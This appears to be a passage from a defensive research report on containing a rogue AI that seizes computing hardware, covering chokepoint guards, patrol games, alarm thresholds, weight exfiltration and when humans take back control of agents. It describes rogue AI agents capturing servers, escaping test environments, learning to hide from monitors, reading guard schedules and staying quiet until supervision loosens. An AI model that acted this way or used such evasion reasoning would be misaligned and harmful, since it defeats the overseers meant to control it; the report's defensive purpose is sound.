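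The assumption fits some rogue AI losses better than others. Once a model's weights are on someone else's disk, nobody can reliably get them back. A captured cluster is easier to recover, and OpenAI began removing its agents from one within about a day. If better monitoring let owners retake half of the large captures that would otherwise last, the figure for case A would fall from 4.7% to 2.4%. Halving arrivals would achieve the same reduction, but this one would come entirely from detection and response.

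Case B is a second exception because its rate of shared catastrophes depends on how many chips the AI holds, whereas the floor is calculated by taking that rate as given. In case B, doubling the net decay rate cuts the expected number of threshold-size jumps by 72% without changing the size of any site.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that heavy tails can make risk infinite under a measure that weights large losses exponentially. In their simulation with lognormal losses, the estimate jumped between 13.9 and 89.9 as the sample grew, and capping losses stabilized it at 2.72. But the infinite result depends on how the measure values enormous losses. The chance of crossing a fixed threshold is finite with or without a cap. A rogue AI that is already very hard to contain may also not be much worse with ten times the chips.

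The practical argument for prevention is stronger. In one of the paper's simulations, review alone leaves a 0.066% chance of an unblocked catastrophe per session, or about 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year. A rogue AI can also exploit small chances by trying repeatedly. Against a guard that stops 99% of independent attempts, it has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, or about five weeks at 60 attempts a month. If every account is limited to a few thousand chips, repeated attempts on one account can't produce a threshold-size jump.

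### If the AI goes elsewhere

The most obvious objection to guarding chokepoints is displacement, where blocked attempts shift to less protected targets. Suppose defenders protect all the large sites they know of, but half of the blocked attempts reach equally large sites they missed. The chance in case A then goes back up to 2.4%, so displacement cancels half of the benefit.

When an AI's attempt on one target is blocked, the size of the target it moves to matters more than whether it moves. If the AI always moved to sites of ordinary size, only 1 in 250 blocked attempts would still lead to a threshold-size jump, and the protection would keep nearly all of its value. Displacement is therefore most serious for data centres, because several hundred of them probably exceed the threshold. It is less serious for cloud providers' administrative systems, because few other systems control as many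 chips.

Crime research gives some reason for optimism. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 quasi-experimental studies of interventions in medium-sized or large areas and found that displacement was not common. Studies of policing at small crime hot spots have even found benefits for nearby places. But displacement is probably more common among AI attackers than among street criminals. A burglar knows certain streets and has to travel to others, while one of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets in a single test run.

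Nagaraj and Lee model a related shift, in which an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that defenders can monitor and one that they can't. In their example, heavy spending on detection raises the share of the attacker's effort in the unmonitored channel from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm through that channel rises from 0.15 to 0.40. They conclude that detection increases the tail risk of catastrophe.

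In the same equations, detection also cuts undetected harm through the monitored channel from about 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm drops from 1.08 to 0.40. Detection makes the outcome worse only if harm through the unmonitored channel is several times more serious per unit, as it might be if that harm is irreversible. The result also depends on the attacker's effort staying constant, but an AI that loses chips while it searches for a new route can put in less effort.

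### If the AI studies the guards

Ranking by past losses treats attacks as random, but a capable attacker studies the defences before choosing a target. The standard tool for this problem is the Stackelberg security game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that the defender first commits to a patrol or inspection strategy, and the attacker observes it and responds. The US Transportation Security Administration tested GUARDS, a system based on this kind of game, for possible use at more than 400 airports.

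The defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it usually assigns them at random, with chosen probabilities. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) defines the defender's problem as choosing the probabilities that minimise expected losses when the attacker knows them and picks the best response. The attacker knows how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards are on a given day.

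Suppose one security team can watch only one of three clusters at a time, with 40,000, 20,000 and 12,000 chips. An attack succeeds unless the team is watching that cluster. The team does best by watching the largest cluster two thirds of the time and the second largest one third of the time, so that attacking either one gains the AI the same average of 13,333 chips. The smallest cluster gets no guard because attacking it would gain the AI only 12,000.

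| Schedule | Expected loss if the AI knows only the probabilities | Expected loss if it can see where the team is |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch the largest | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Watch each a third of the time | 26,667 | 33,333 |
| Watch the largest two thirds of the time, the second one third | 13,333 | 26,667 |

Randomizing with equal odds is worse here than not randomizing at all. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) warns more generally that an intelligent attacker may exploit a defender who simply picks at random.

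The second column shows how much depends on secrecy. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) notes that most models, including those behind deployed systems, assume the attacker can't see which targets are currently protected. It also shows that allowing for leaks can make a key step in computing the best defence NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A rogue AI inside the defenders' network might read the team's schedule. In the example, this doubles the loss from the best schedule and makes a permanent guard on the largest cluster the better choice.

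The basic game also assumes that the attacker can attack only one target at a time, but a rogue AI with many copies could attack all three clusters at once. The defender would then do best to watch the largest cluster, and would be certain to lose 32,000 chips.

The threshold makes random patrols even less attractive for containment. All three clusters exceed 10,000 chips, so they are equally good targets if only crossing the threshold matters. The best patrol schedule covers each cluster a third of the time, so the AI succeeds two thirds of the time. With 300 such sites and 30 teams, it succeeds 90% of the time. Patrols are suited to a handful of targets, so protecting hundreds requires permanent limits that work without a guard present.

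Past incidents are also weaker evidence because attackers choose their targets strategically. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most recorded attacks come from criminals who prefer easy targets, while the attacker most likely to cause a catastrophe may leave no record until it succeeds. If so, more years of data on small thefts would barely improve an estimate of the largest ones. Defenders should therefore keep a large site on the list even if nobody has ever attacked it.

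### If guards weaken as AI improves

Protection that stops today's models may fail against next year's, as AISI's hardened network did against GPT-6 Astra. Suppose guards at large sites initially let 10% of would-be captures through. If that fraction stayed constant, the five-year chance in case A would be about 0.5%. If it doubled every year until the guards stopped nothing, the chance would be 2.4%.

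Nagaraj and Lee distinguish defences by whether their cost rises as attackers improve. Detection has to keep pace with attackers, so its cost grows with their capability. If defenders discount future costs at 15% a year and attackers improve by 10% a year, the total cost in today's money is 20 times the first year's rate of spending, rising to 100 times if attackers improve by 14% a year. Removing a dangerous ability costs the same however fast attackers improve, because they can't use it once it is gone.

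Nagaraj and Lee caution against treating detection and removal of the ability as two ways to achieve the same goal, because detection limits recoverable harm while removal protects against irreversible harm. They also distinguish outright removal from hardening, which reduces the danger without eliminating it. Hardening can hold risk steady if defenders keep adding to it, but a sufficiently capable attacker will eventually overcome any fixed amount.

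Most guards at chokepoints, such as two-person approval, better passwords and stricter access rules, harden a route without removing it, so a more capable AI might still find a way through. Disconnecting a cluster from its neighbours comes closer to removing the route, although somebody can reconnect it. A software limit on each account falls in between, since a flaw in that software could lift every limit at once. These weaknesses are a reason to prefer physical separation where owners can tolerate it, and to retest all other guards whenever a much more capable model appears.

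The paper uses this reasoning to justify an extreme budget. It combines ordinary harm and catastrophic harm. Ordinary harm falls as detection spending rises. Catastrophic harm falls as prevention spending rises, but grows with detection because of deflection. In the example, detection should get nothing once attacker capability passes 2.46 on the paper's scale.

That cut-off depends heavily on the assumed deflection. If detection instead reduced catastrophic harm half as fast as prevention does, the cut-off would rise to 7.4. Doubling the budget while keeping the paper's deflection would raise it to 18. The result isn't a good reason to abandon detection, especially where owners can still retake a captured cluster.

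### If control becomes too central

A single authority with power over every large cluster could enforce high standards and shut down a captured site quickly, but it would also be the most valuable target for a rogue AI. Suppose a central system cut the five-year chance in case A from 4.7% to 0.5%, but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of being captured by the AI. Over 60 months, this would add a risk of 0.6%, more than the risk remaining at the sites. The system would still be worthwhile on these numbers, but at a monthly chance of 1 in 1,000 it would increase the total risk.

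Nagaraj and Lee find a similar effect for shared providers. Attacking a provider takes more resources than attacking one customer, but the gain grows with the number of institutions that depend on it. In their illustration, a profit-seeking attacker prefers the provider once about 36 institutions depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants disruption and has little fear of punishment prefers it once five do. A rogue AI is closer to the second type because prosecution means little to it, though it could still lose its foothold if discovered.

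Central monitoring can also fail everywhere in the same way. If AI monitors share one underlying model, they share its blind spots. When the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten monitors has 37% of the error variance of one, and the average of a thousand still has 30%. A few monitors built on different models would reduce error more than hundreds of copies of the same one.

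Letting each company choose its own level of protection also has drawbacks. A company pays the full cost of protecting its systems, but some of the benefit goes to others that an intruder would have reached through it. In a simulated network of 200 companies, Nagaraj and Lee find that a mandatory minimum level of protection lowers expected harm by 39%. In their model, each company's best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do, so meetings and voluntary pledges wouldn't help.

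A government could require every large site to limit what one account can command, while each owner keeps its own administrators and keys. This would somewhat slow the response to an emergency, but it would avoid creating one system that can command every chip. It would also limit the government's ability to switch off a rival's or critic's computers, a power that would be dangerous even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

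### If small footholds get too little attention

Moving money to chokepoints could leave too little for routine removal. At a removal rate of 0.05, the AI in the running example reaches 10,000 chips in 46 months without capturing a large site, so even perfect protection of those sites wouldn't stop it. Chokepoints deserve priority only once removal exceeds the compounding rate of 0.15 by enough to cover errors in both estimates. In case B, the minimum removal rate is 0.21 unless defenders also protect the large sites.

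Small footholds can also defeat segmentation. Nagaraj and Lee consider a network in which a well-placed intrusion would spread to 80% of the agents. Dividing the network into 16 isolated segments limits one intrusion to 5%, but an attacker with a foothold in four segments reaches 20%, and one with a foothold in all 16 reaches the original 80%. Similarly, a rogue AI with an account in every division of a data centre could still collect 10,000 chips.

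Dividing the system helps more if the AI must break into each part separately. If one stolen password opens all 16 segments, the division offers almost no protection. If the segments have separate passwords and administrators, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, it has about a 7% chance of reaching four or more. Removing small footholds early also gives the AI less time to accumulate them.

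Routine removal therefore also helps defend the chokepoints, even in case A. The arrival rate in that case stays constant only while at least one working copy survives, and a segment's separate locks are useful only if defenders evict the intruder after it opens one and before it opens the next. Neither task requires unlimited spending on every rented chip.

| Situation | Where the next money should go | Main risk of that choice |
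|---|---|---|
| Removal is slower than the AI's growth | Faster removal and slower purchases, until holdings shrink with some margin | A large capture in the meantime |
| Holdings shrink, captures don't depend on size, and a few systems carry most of the threshold-size risk | Protection of those systems | Displacement to a large site that defenders missed |
| Holdings shrink, captures don't depend on size, and hundreds of sites are equally useful to the AI | Limits on how many chips one account can command, at every large site | One password or software flaw that opens many divisions |
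| Captures rise in proportion to size | Removal or protection, whichever cuts expected threshold-size jumps more per dollar | A fall in removal that makes captures self-sustaining |
| Nobody knows how captures depend on size | Enough removal to be safe in case B, then protection of large sites | Spending on removal that case A doesn't need |
| Owners can retake captured chips within hours | Monitoring and response at large sites, alongside protection | An AI that entrenches itself faster than expected |
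| AI capability is rising quickly | Physical separation first, then repeated tests of the remaining guards | Lost productivity, which tempts staff to reconnect systems |

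## Set alarms and response times

Smooth growth gives defenders time to react. At a net growth rate of 0.10 a month, a rogue AI that has just passed 1,000 H100-equivalents takes ln(10)/0.10 = 23 months to reach the danger threshold of 10,000. An alarm at 1,000 therefore leaves almost two years to speed up removal. A resource jump can take the AI from a few hundred chips to more than 10,000 overnight, with no warning. Defenders need both an alarm for gradual growth and a way to retake hardware quickly after a jump.

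### How early a count alarm must sound

The right alarm level depends on how long the response takes. If defenders need six months to tighten identity checks and train investigators, the alarm has to sound when the AI holds 10,000 × exp(−6 × monthly growth rate) chips. That is about 5,500 chips at a growth rate of 0.10 a month, but only about 630 at 0.46, the fastest growth in Ånestrand's scenario. If defenders find only half of the rogue chips, they sound the alarm 7 months late at a growth rate of 0.10.

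Defenders can also watch how quickly the rogue population recovers from disturbances. A system that is about to lose stability usually recovers more slowly after each disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework for early-warning signals. In the running example with a steady supply of new footholds, 63% of any temporary excess disappears within 10 months when the net decay rate is 0.10 per month, but this takes 50 months when the rate is 0.02. If each bump in the count takes longer to fade than the last, the margin of removal over growth is shrinking, even if the count has barely risen.

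This signal works when conditions drift slowly towards a tipping point. The capture of a data centre is closer to what *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* calls shock-induced tipping, in which a single disturbance pushes a stable system into a different state. According to *Predictability of Critical Transitions* (2015), jumps caused purely by noise are very difficult, if not impossible, to predict. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) adds that the idea of "small noise" is no longer useful when noise has a heavy tail, because a large shock within any given period is no longer improbable.

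### Why the safer outbreak sets off more alarms

An alarm set at 1,000 chips can be on more of the time in the less dangerous case. In the captured-sites example with exponential sizes, the AI holds more than 1,000 chips about half the time in the long run, but its chance of crossing the danger threshold in 60 months is 0.01%. With Pareto sizes, it holds more than 1,000 chips about a fifth of the time, but its chance of crossing is 5.1%. Captures in this example don't depend on how many chips the AI already has, so with Pareto sizes about four in five of the very large captures would happen while the AI held fewer than 1,000 chips.

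Insurance mathematics explains the pattern. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* notes that in the classical model, an insurer can be ruined only when a claim arrives. Similarly, an AI whose holdings shrink between captures can cross the threshold only at a capture. *Path decomposition of ruinous behavior for a general Lévy insurance risk process* (2011) describes two routes to a very high level, both involving a huge jump from an ordinary position. The jump either passes the level or lands just short of it, and in the second case an ordinary jump crosses it within a limited time. On either route, a count alarm would sound only after the huge jump. *Overshoots and undershoots of Lévy processes* finds that when a huge jump causes the crossing, it comes early in the path, so a long period of growth needn't precede it.

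### EleutherAI's claims about warning signs

EleutherAI built its model of uncooperative AI labour as a step towards an early-warning system, though it doesn't claim to have one yet. It concludes that failure is generally smooth, but not necessarily slow. Among simulated worlds where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the median world crosses 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour catches up with human labour. The fastest quarter cross within about five months, and the slowest quarter take more than three years.

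As EleutherAI points out, the smoothness depends on constant rates and disappears if leakage suddenly jumps.

EleutherAI also finds that observed misbehaviour is a useful but imperfect signal of whether a simulated world will end well. Overall, 35% of its simulated worlds do. Among worlds where observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI labour matches human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of worlds where it is above today's level. When AI labour reaches five times human labour, the corresponding figures are 79% and 22%.

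These percentages imply that the earlier check would raise an alarm in almost nine in ten of the worlds that end badly, but also in two thirds of those that end well. Waiting for the later check would reduce false alarms to about half of the good worlds, but would leave less time to act. A low reading doesn't guarantee safety, because every good path in the simulations has a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it. The percentages also assume that rates stay constant after the check, so they don't cover a later jump.

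The third claim is that a sudden failure causes a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour. Suppose monitors catch 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%. The observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, because the new uncooperative AI needs time to learn to hide better. If it eventually reduces the catch rate to 1%, the observed rate falls back to 0.5%.

EleutherAI predicts that the hump will follow a jump in a rate, but has not yet found evidence for it. The prediction doesn't require constant rates, but it does depend on evasion taking time, so an AI that already knew how to avoid the monitors might leave no hump. Even if the prediction is right, the hump appears after the jump, so it can speed up the response but can't give advance notice.

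Slow failures can be harder to see. EleutherAI simulated a world in which nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative but monitors catch only about 7% of misbehaviour. The observed rate of misbehaviour matches today's, and the simulated world drifts to near-total takeover with no obvious sign. EleutherAI considers such poor monitoring implausible and uses the case only as an illustration.

### How much use the AI gets from a captured cluster

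Owners can take captured hardware back, so the damage depends partly on how long the AI keeps it. Suppose the AI captures C units (H100-equivalents), nobody acts for w days, and defenders then reclaim half of the remaining units every h days. The AI uses Cw unit-days during the delay. After that, its holdings fall as C × 2^(−t/h), which adds another Ch/ln 2. Its total use is therefore

U = C(w + h/ln 2).

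For a capture of 12,000 units, this gives:

| Response | Peak | Time above 10,000 units | Total use in unit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, half-life of 12 hours | 12,000 | 3 hours | 8,700 |
| Immediate, half-life of two days | 12,000 | 13 hours | 35,000 |
| Three days' delay, then a half-life of 12 hours | 12,000 | 75 hours | 45,000 |
| Immediate, but units stay in rogue hands for four months on average | 12,000 | 22 days | 1.5 million |

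The 100-chip foothold in the running example uses about 30,000 unit-days of computing before it disappears. A captured cluster with a two-day half-life therefore provides slightly more than that.

Each day of delay adds 12,000 unit-days, which is more than the total for an immediate response with a 12-hour half-life. Faster detection helps only if somebody acts on it. For example, OpenAI's agents kept control of an internal server for nine days despite an early alert.

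*StepShield* (2026) measures detectors of rogue agents by how many cases they find and how early they raise the alarm. If a detector catches 80% of rogue runs, but only half of those early enough to intervene, its joint score is 40%. A detector can also raise the alarm too early, in response to harmless behaviour before the agent has done anything wrong.

The formula leaves out any new hardware the AI captures using the hardware it already controls. It also assumes that the last machines are as easy to find as the first, which is probably optimistic.

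### Peak harm, accumulated harm and copied weights

Some harms need many chips at once. For example, an AI might need thousands of copies of itself to attack hundreds of networks in one night, before defenders can warn each other. Every response in the table leaves the peak at 12,000 units, so reclaiming chips faster helps only if the AI loses them before it finishes preparing the attack. Limiting how many chips one account can command lowers the peak.

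Other harms require accumulated hardware use, such as a long search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose the search takes 20,000 unit-days and the AI can save its progress. The AI finishes in about two and a half days if its hardware has a two-day half-life, but with a 12-hour half-life it runs out of hardware before it is halfway through.

A small outbreak can finish the same project without setting off an alarm based on chip count. The shrinking 100-chip foothold accumulates 20,000 chip-days in about 11 months without ever holding more than 100 chips. Defenders who worry about accumulated harm should therefore track total chip-days as well as the current count. A few chips running for a long time can't fully replace many chips running briefly, because some work needs many closely connected chips, and a slow search gives software vendors time to fix the flaws.

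A third kind of harm comes from steps that defenders can't undo. An owner can wipe and reuse an occupied server, but nobody can reliably recall a weights file once it has been copied. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters takes up 244 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about 33 minutes, so reclaiming the cluster within 12 hours would be far too late to prevent the copy. If outgoing traffic were capped at a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take more than five hours, which gives an automatic monitor a realistic chance to stop it.

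Copies also affect when it is safe to declare an incident over. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant clones could restart a contained AI once defenders relax their measures, so defenders need to search for copies before they reconnect a cluster.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and deliberate, step-by-step escalation by officials against an adversarial AI, which adapts to each response. Circuit-breakers are automatic cut-offs set up in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. But if an adversarial AI captures a cluster, officials have good reason to use a circuit-breaker too, since even one day of deliberation would give the AI 12,000 unit-days. Cutting off one cluster by mistake is tolerable, but people should decide whether to shut down a national network, because a mistake there could be a disaster.

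### When should a human take back control?

Yan and colleagues study the more routine decision of when a person should take over a project from an AI agent that has started making errors, and when to hand it back. Their model has two regimes. In human-directed work, a person chooses what to do and how carefully to check the AI's suggestions. In autonomous work, a fixed AI policy makes the choices with very little checking. Incidents follow a Hawkes process, so each one temporarily makes others more likely. Checking weakens this effect but doesn't remove the baseline risk.

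The controller, a policy trained in simulation, sets the rate of switching between regimes instead of choosing an exact moment. At a constant rate ν, the chance of a switch within time h is 1 − exp(−νh). Each incident adds one to a set of counters that decay at 20 different speeds, so the controller can take account of both recent and older incidents. In a simulated run from Yan and colleagues, the takeover rate rises after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, the person checks less and the rate of handing work back to the AI rises.

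The controller's score rewards progress and quality and penalizes operation, checking, instability and handovers. When runs began under AI control, the controller scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout (higher is better). When they began under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Without the fading counters, its score fell to −97.2, worse than permanent human control, so the timing of past incidents was useful information in this simulation.

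In runs that started under AI control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents triggered others at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. By the paper's formula, an unchecked incident directly triggers about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 further incidents in these three cases. Cost mattered about as much as risk, since raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline cut the human's share of the time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that applied the method could therefore leave a dangerous agent in charge because supervision is expensive, unless it put a high enough price on the harm.

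Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may need an immediate override, and they don't offer their rule as one. Even at the highest switching rate they allow, the AI has a 37% chance of still being in control after a quarter of a time unit, in runs of eight units. They also assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. If detection were delayed, incidents could pile up before anyone took over, which might make constant supervision more valuable.

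The model's most serious limitation for containment is that it fixes the distribution of incident sizes. Direct losses in the simulation range from 0.10 to 0.45, a factor of four and a half, whereas a rogue AI's captures could range from 100 chips to more than 100,000. Bursts of small incidents are a good reason to increase routine supervision, but the protection of a large cluster should not be relaxed just because a month was quiet. A patient AI could also stay quiet on purpose until supervision loosened.

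Yan and colleagues also tested the switching rule only in simulation, not on their records of real agents.

### What to monitor

Completed captures of large clusters would be too rare to give a useful warning. In the illustrative ranking of assets, the rate of threshold-size losses from AI companies' clusters is 0.0003 a month, or about one every 280 years. Near misses are more common. Suppose an intruder must pass three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. With 0.3 attempts a month, the loss rate is the same, but an attempt gets past two barriers about once every 28 years.

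If defenders saw one of those in the first year, they would have strong reason to revise their estimates, because under those estimates the chance of seeing one so soon is only 3.5%. Either attempts are more frequent than they thought or the barriers are weaker. The calculation fails if one stolen password opens several barriers, since the AI could then go straight from an ordinary attempt to a complete capture.

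Useful near misses include an unexplained administrator account, a blocked request for thousands of chips, and an agent found outside its test environment. OpenAI's agents took over the internal server before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a near miss can come weeks before a more serious incident. Each type should trigger a response the owner has agreed to in advance, such as replacing credentials or freezing large allocations.

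The trend in rogue counts is still worth tracking, because it shows whether removal exceeds growth. But a better scan would find more rogue accounts even if their number hadn't changed. EleutherAI found a similar effect in Anthropic's model cards, where newer audits tend to report more misbehaviour in the same AI models. Running the old scan alongside the new one would show how much of an increase is real.

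Outside observers can see some of a rogue AI's activity. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used 14 expert interviews and a literature review to rate 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They consider traffic to inference providers, the companies that run AI models for customers, the most reliable structural point for detection. Monitoring this traffic would help detect an agent that depends on a hosted model, but a rogue AI running its own weights on captured chips doesn't need such a provider.

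Bollinger and colleagues rate replication across infrastructure as highly valuable to detect but hard to observe without regulatory access. They conclude that monitors can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. Near misses at chokepoints are mostly visible only in the owners' private logs, so outside monitors would depend on data-sharing arrangements with infrastructure providers, which Bollinger and colleagues recommend.
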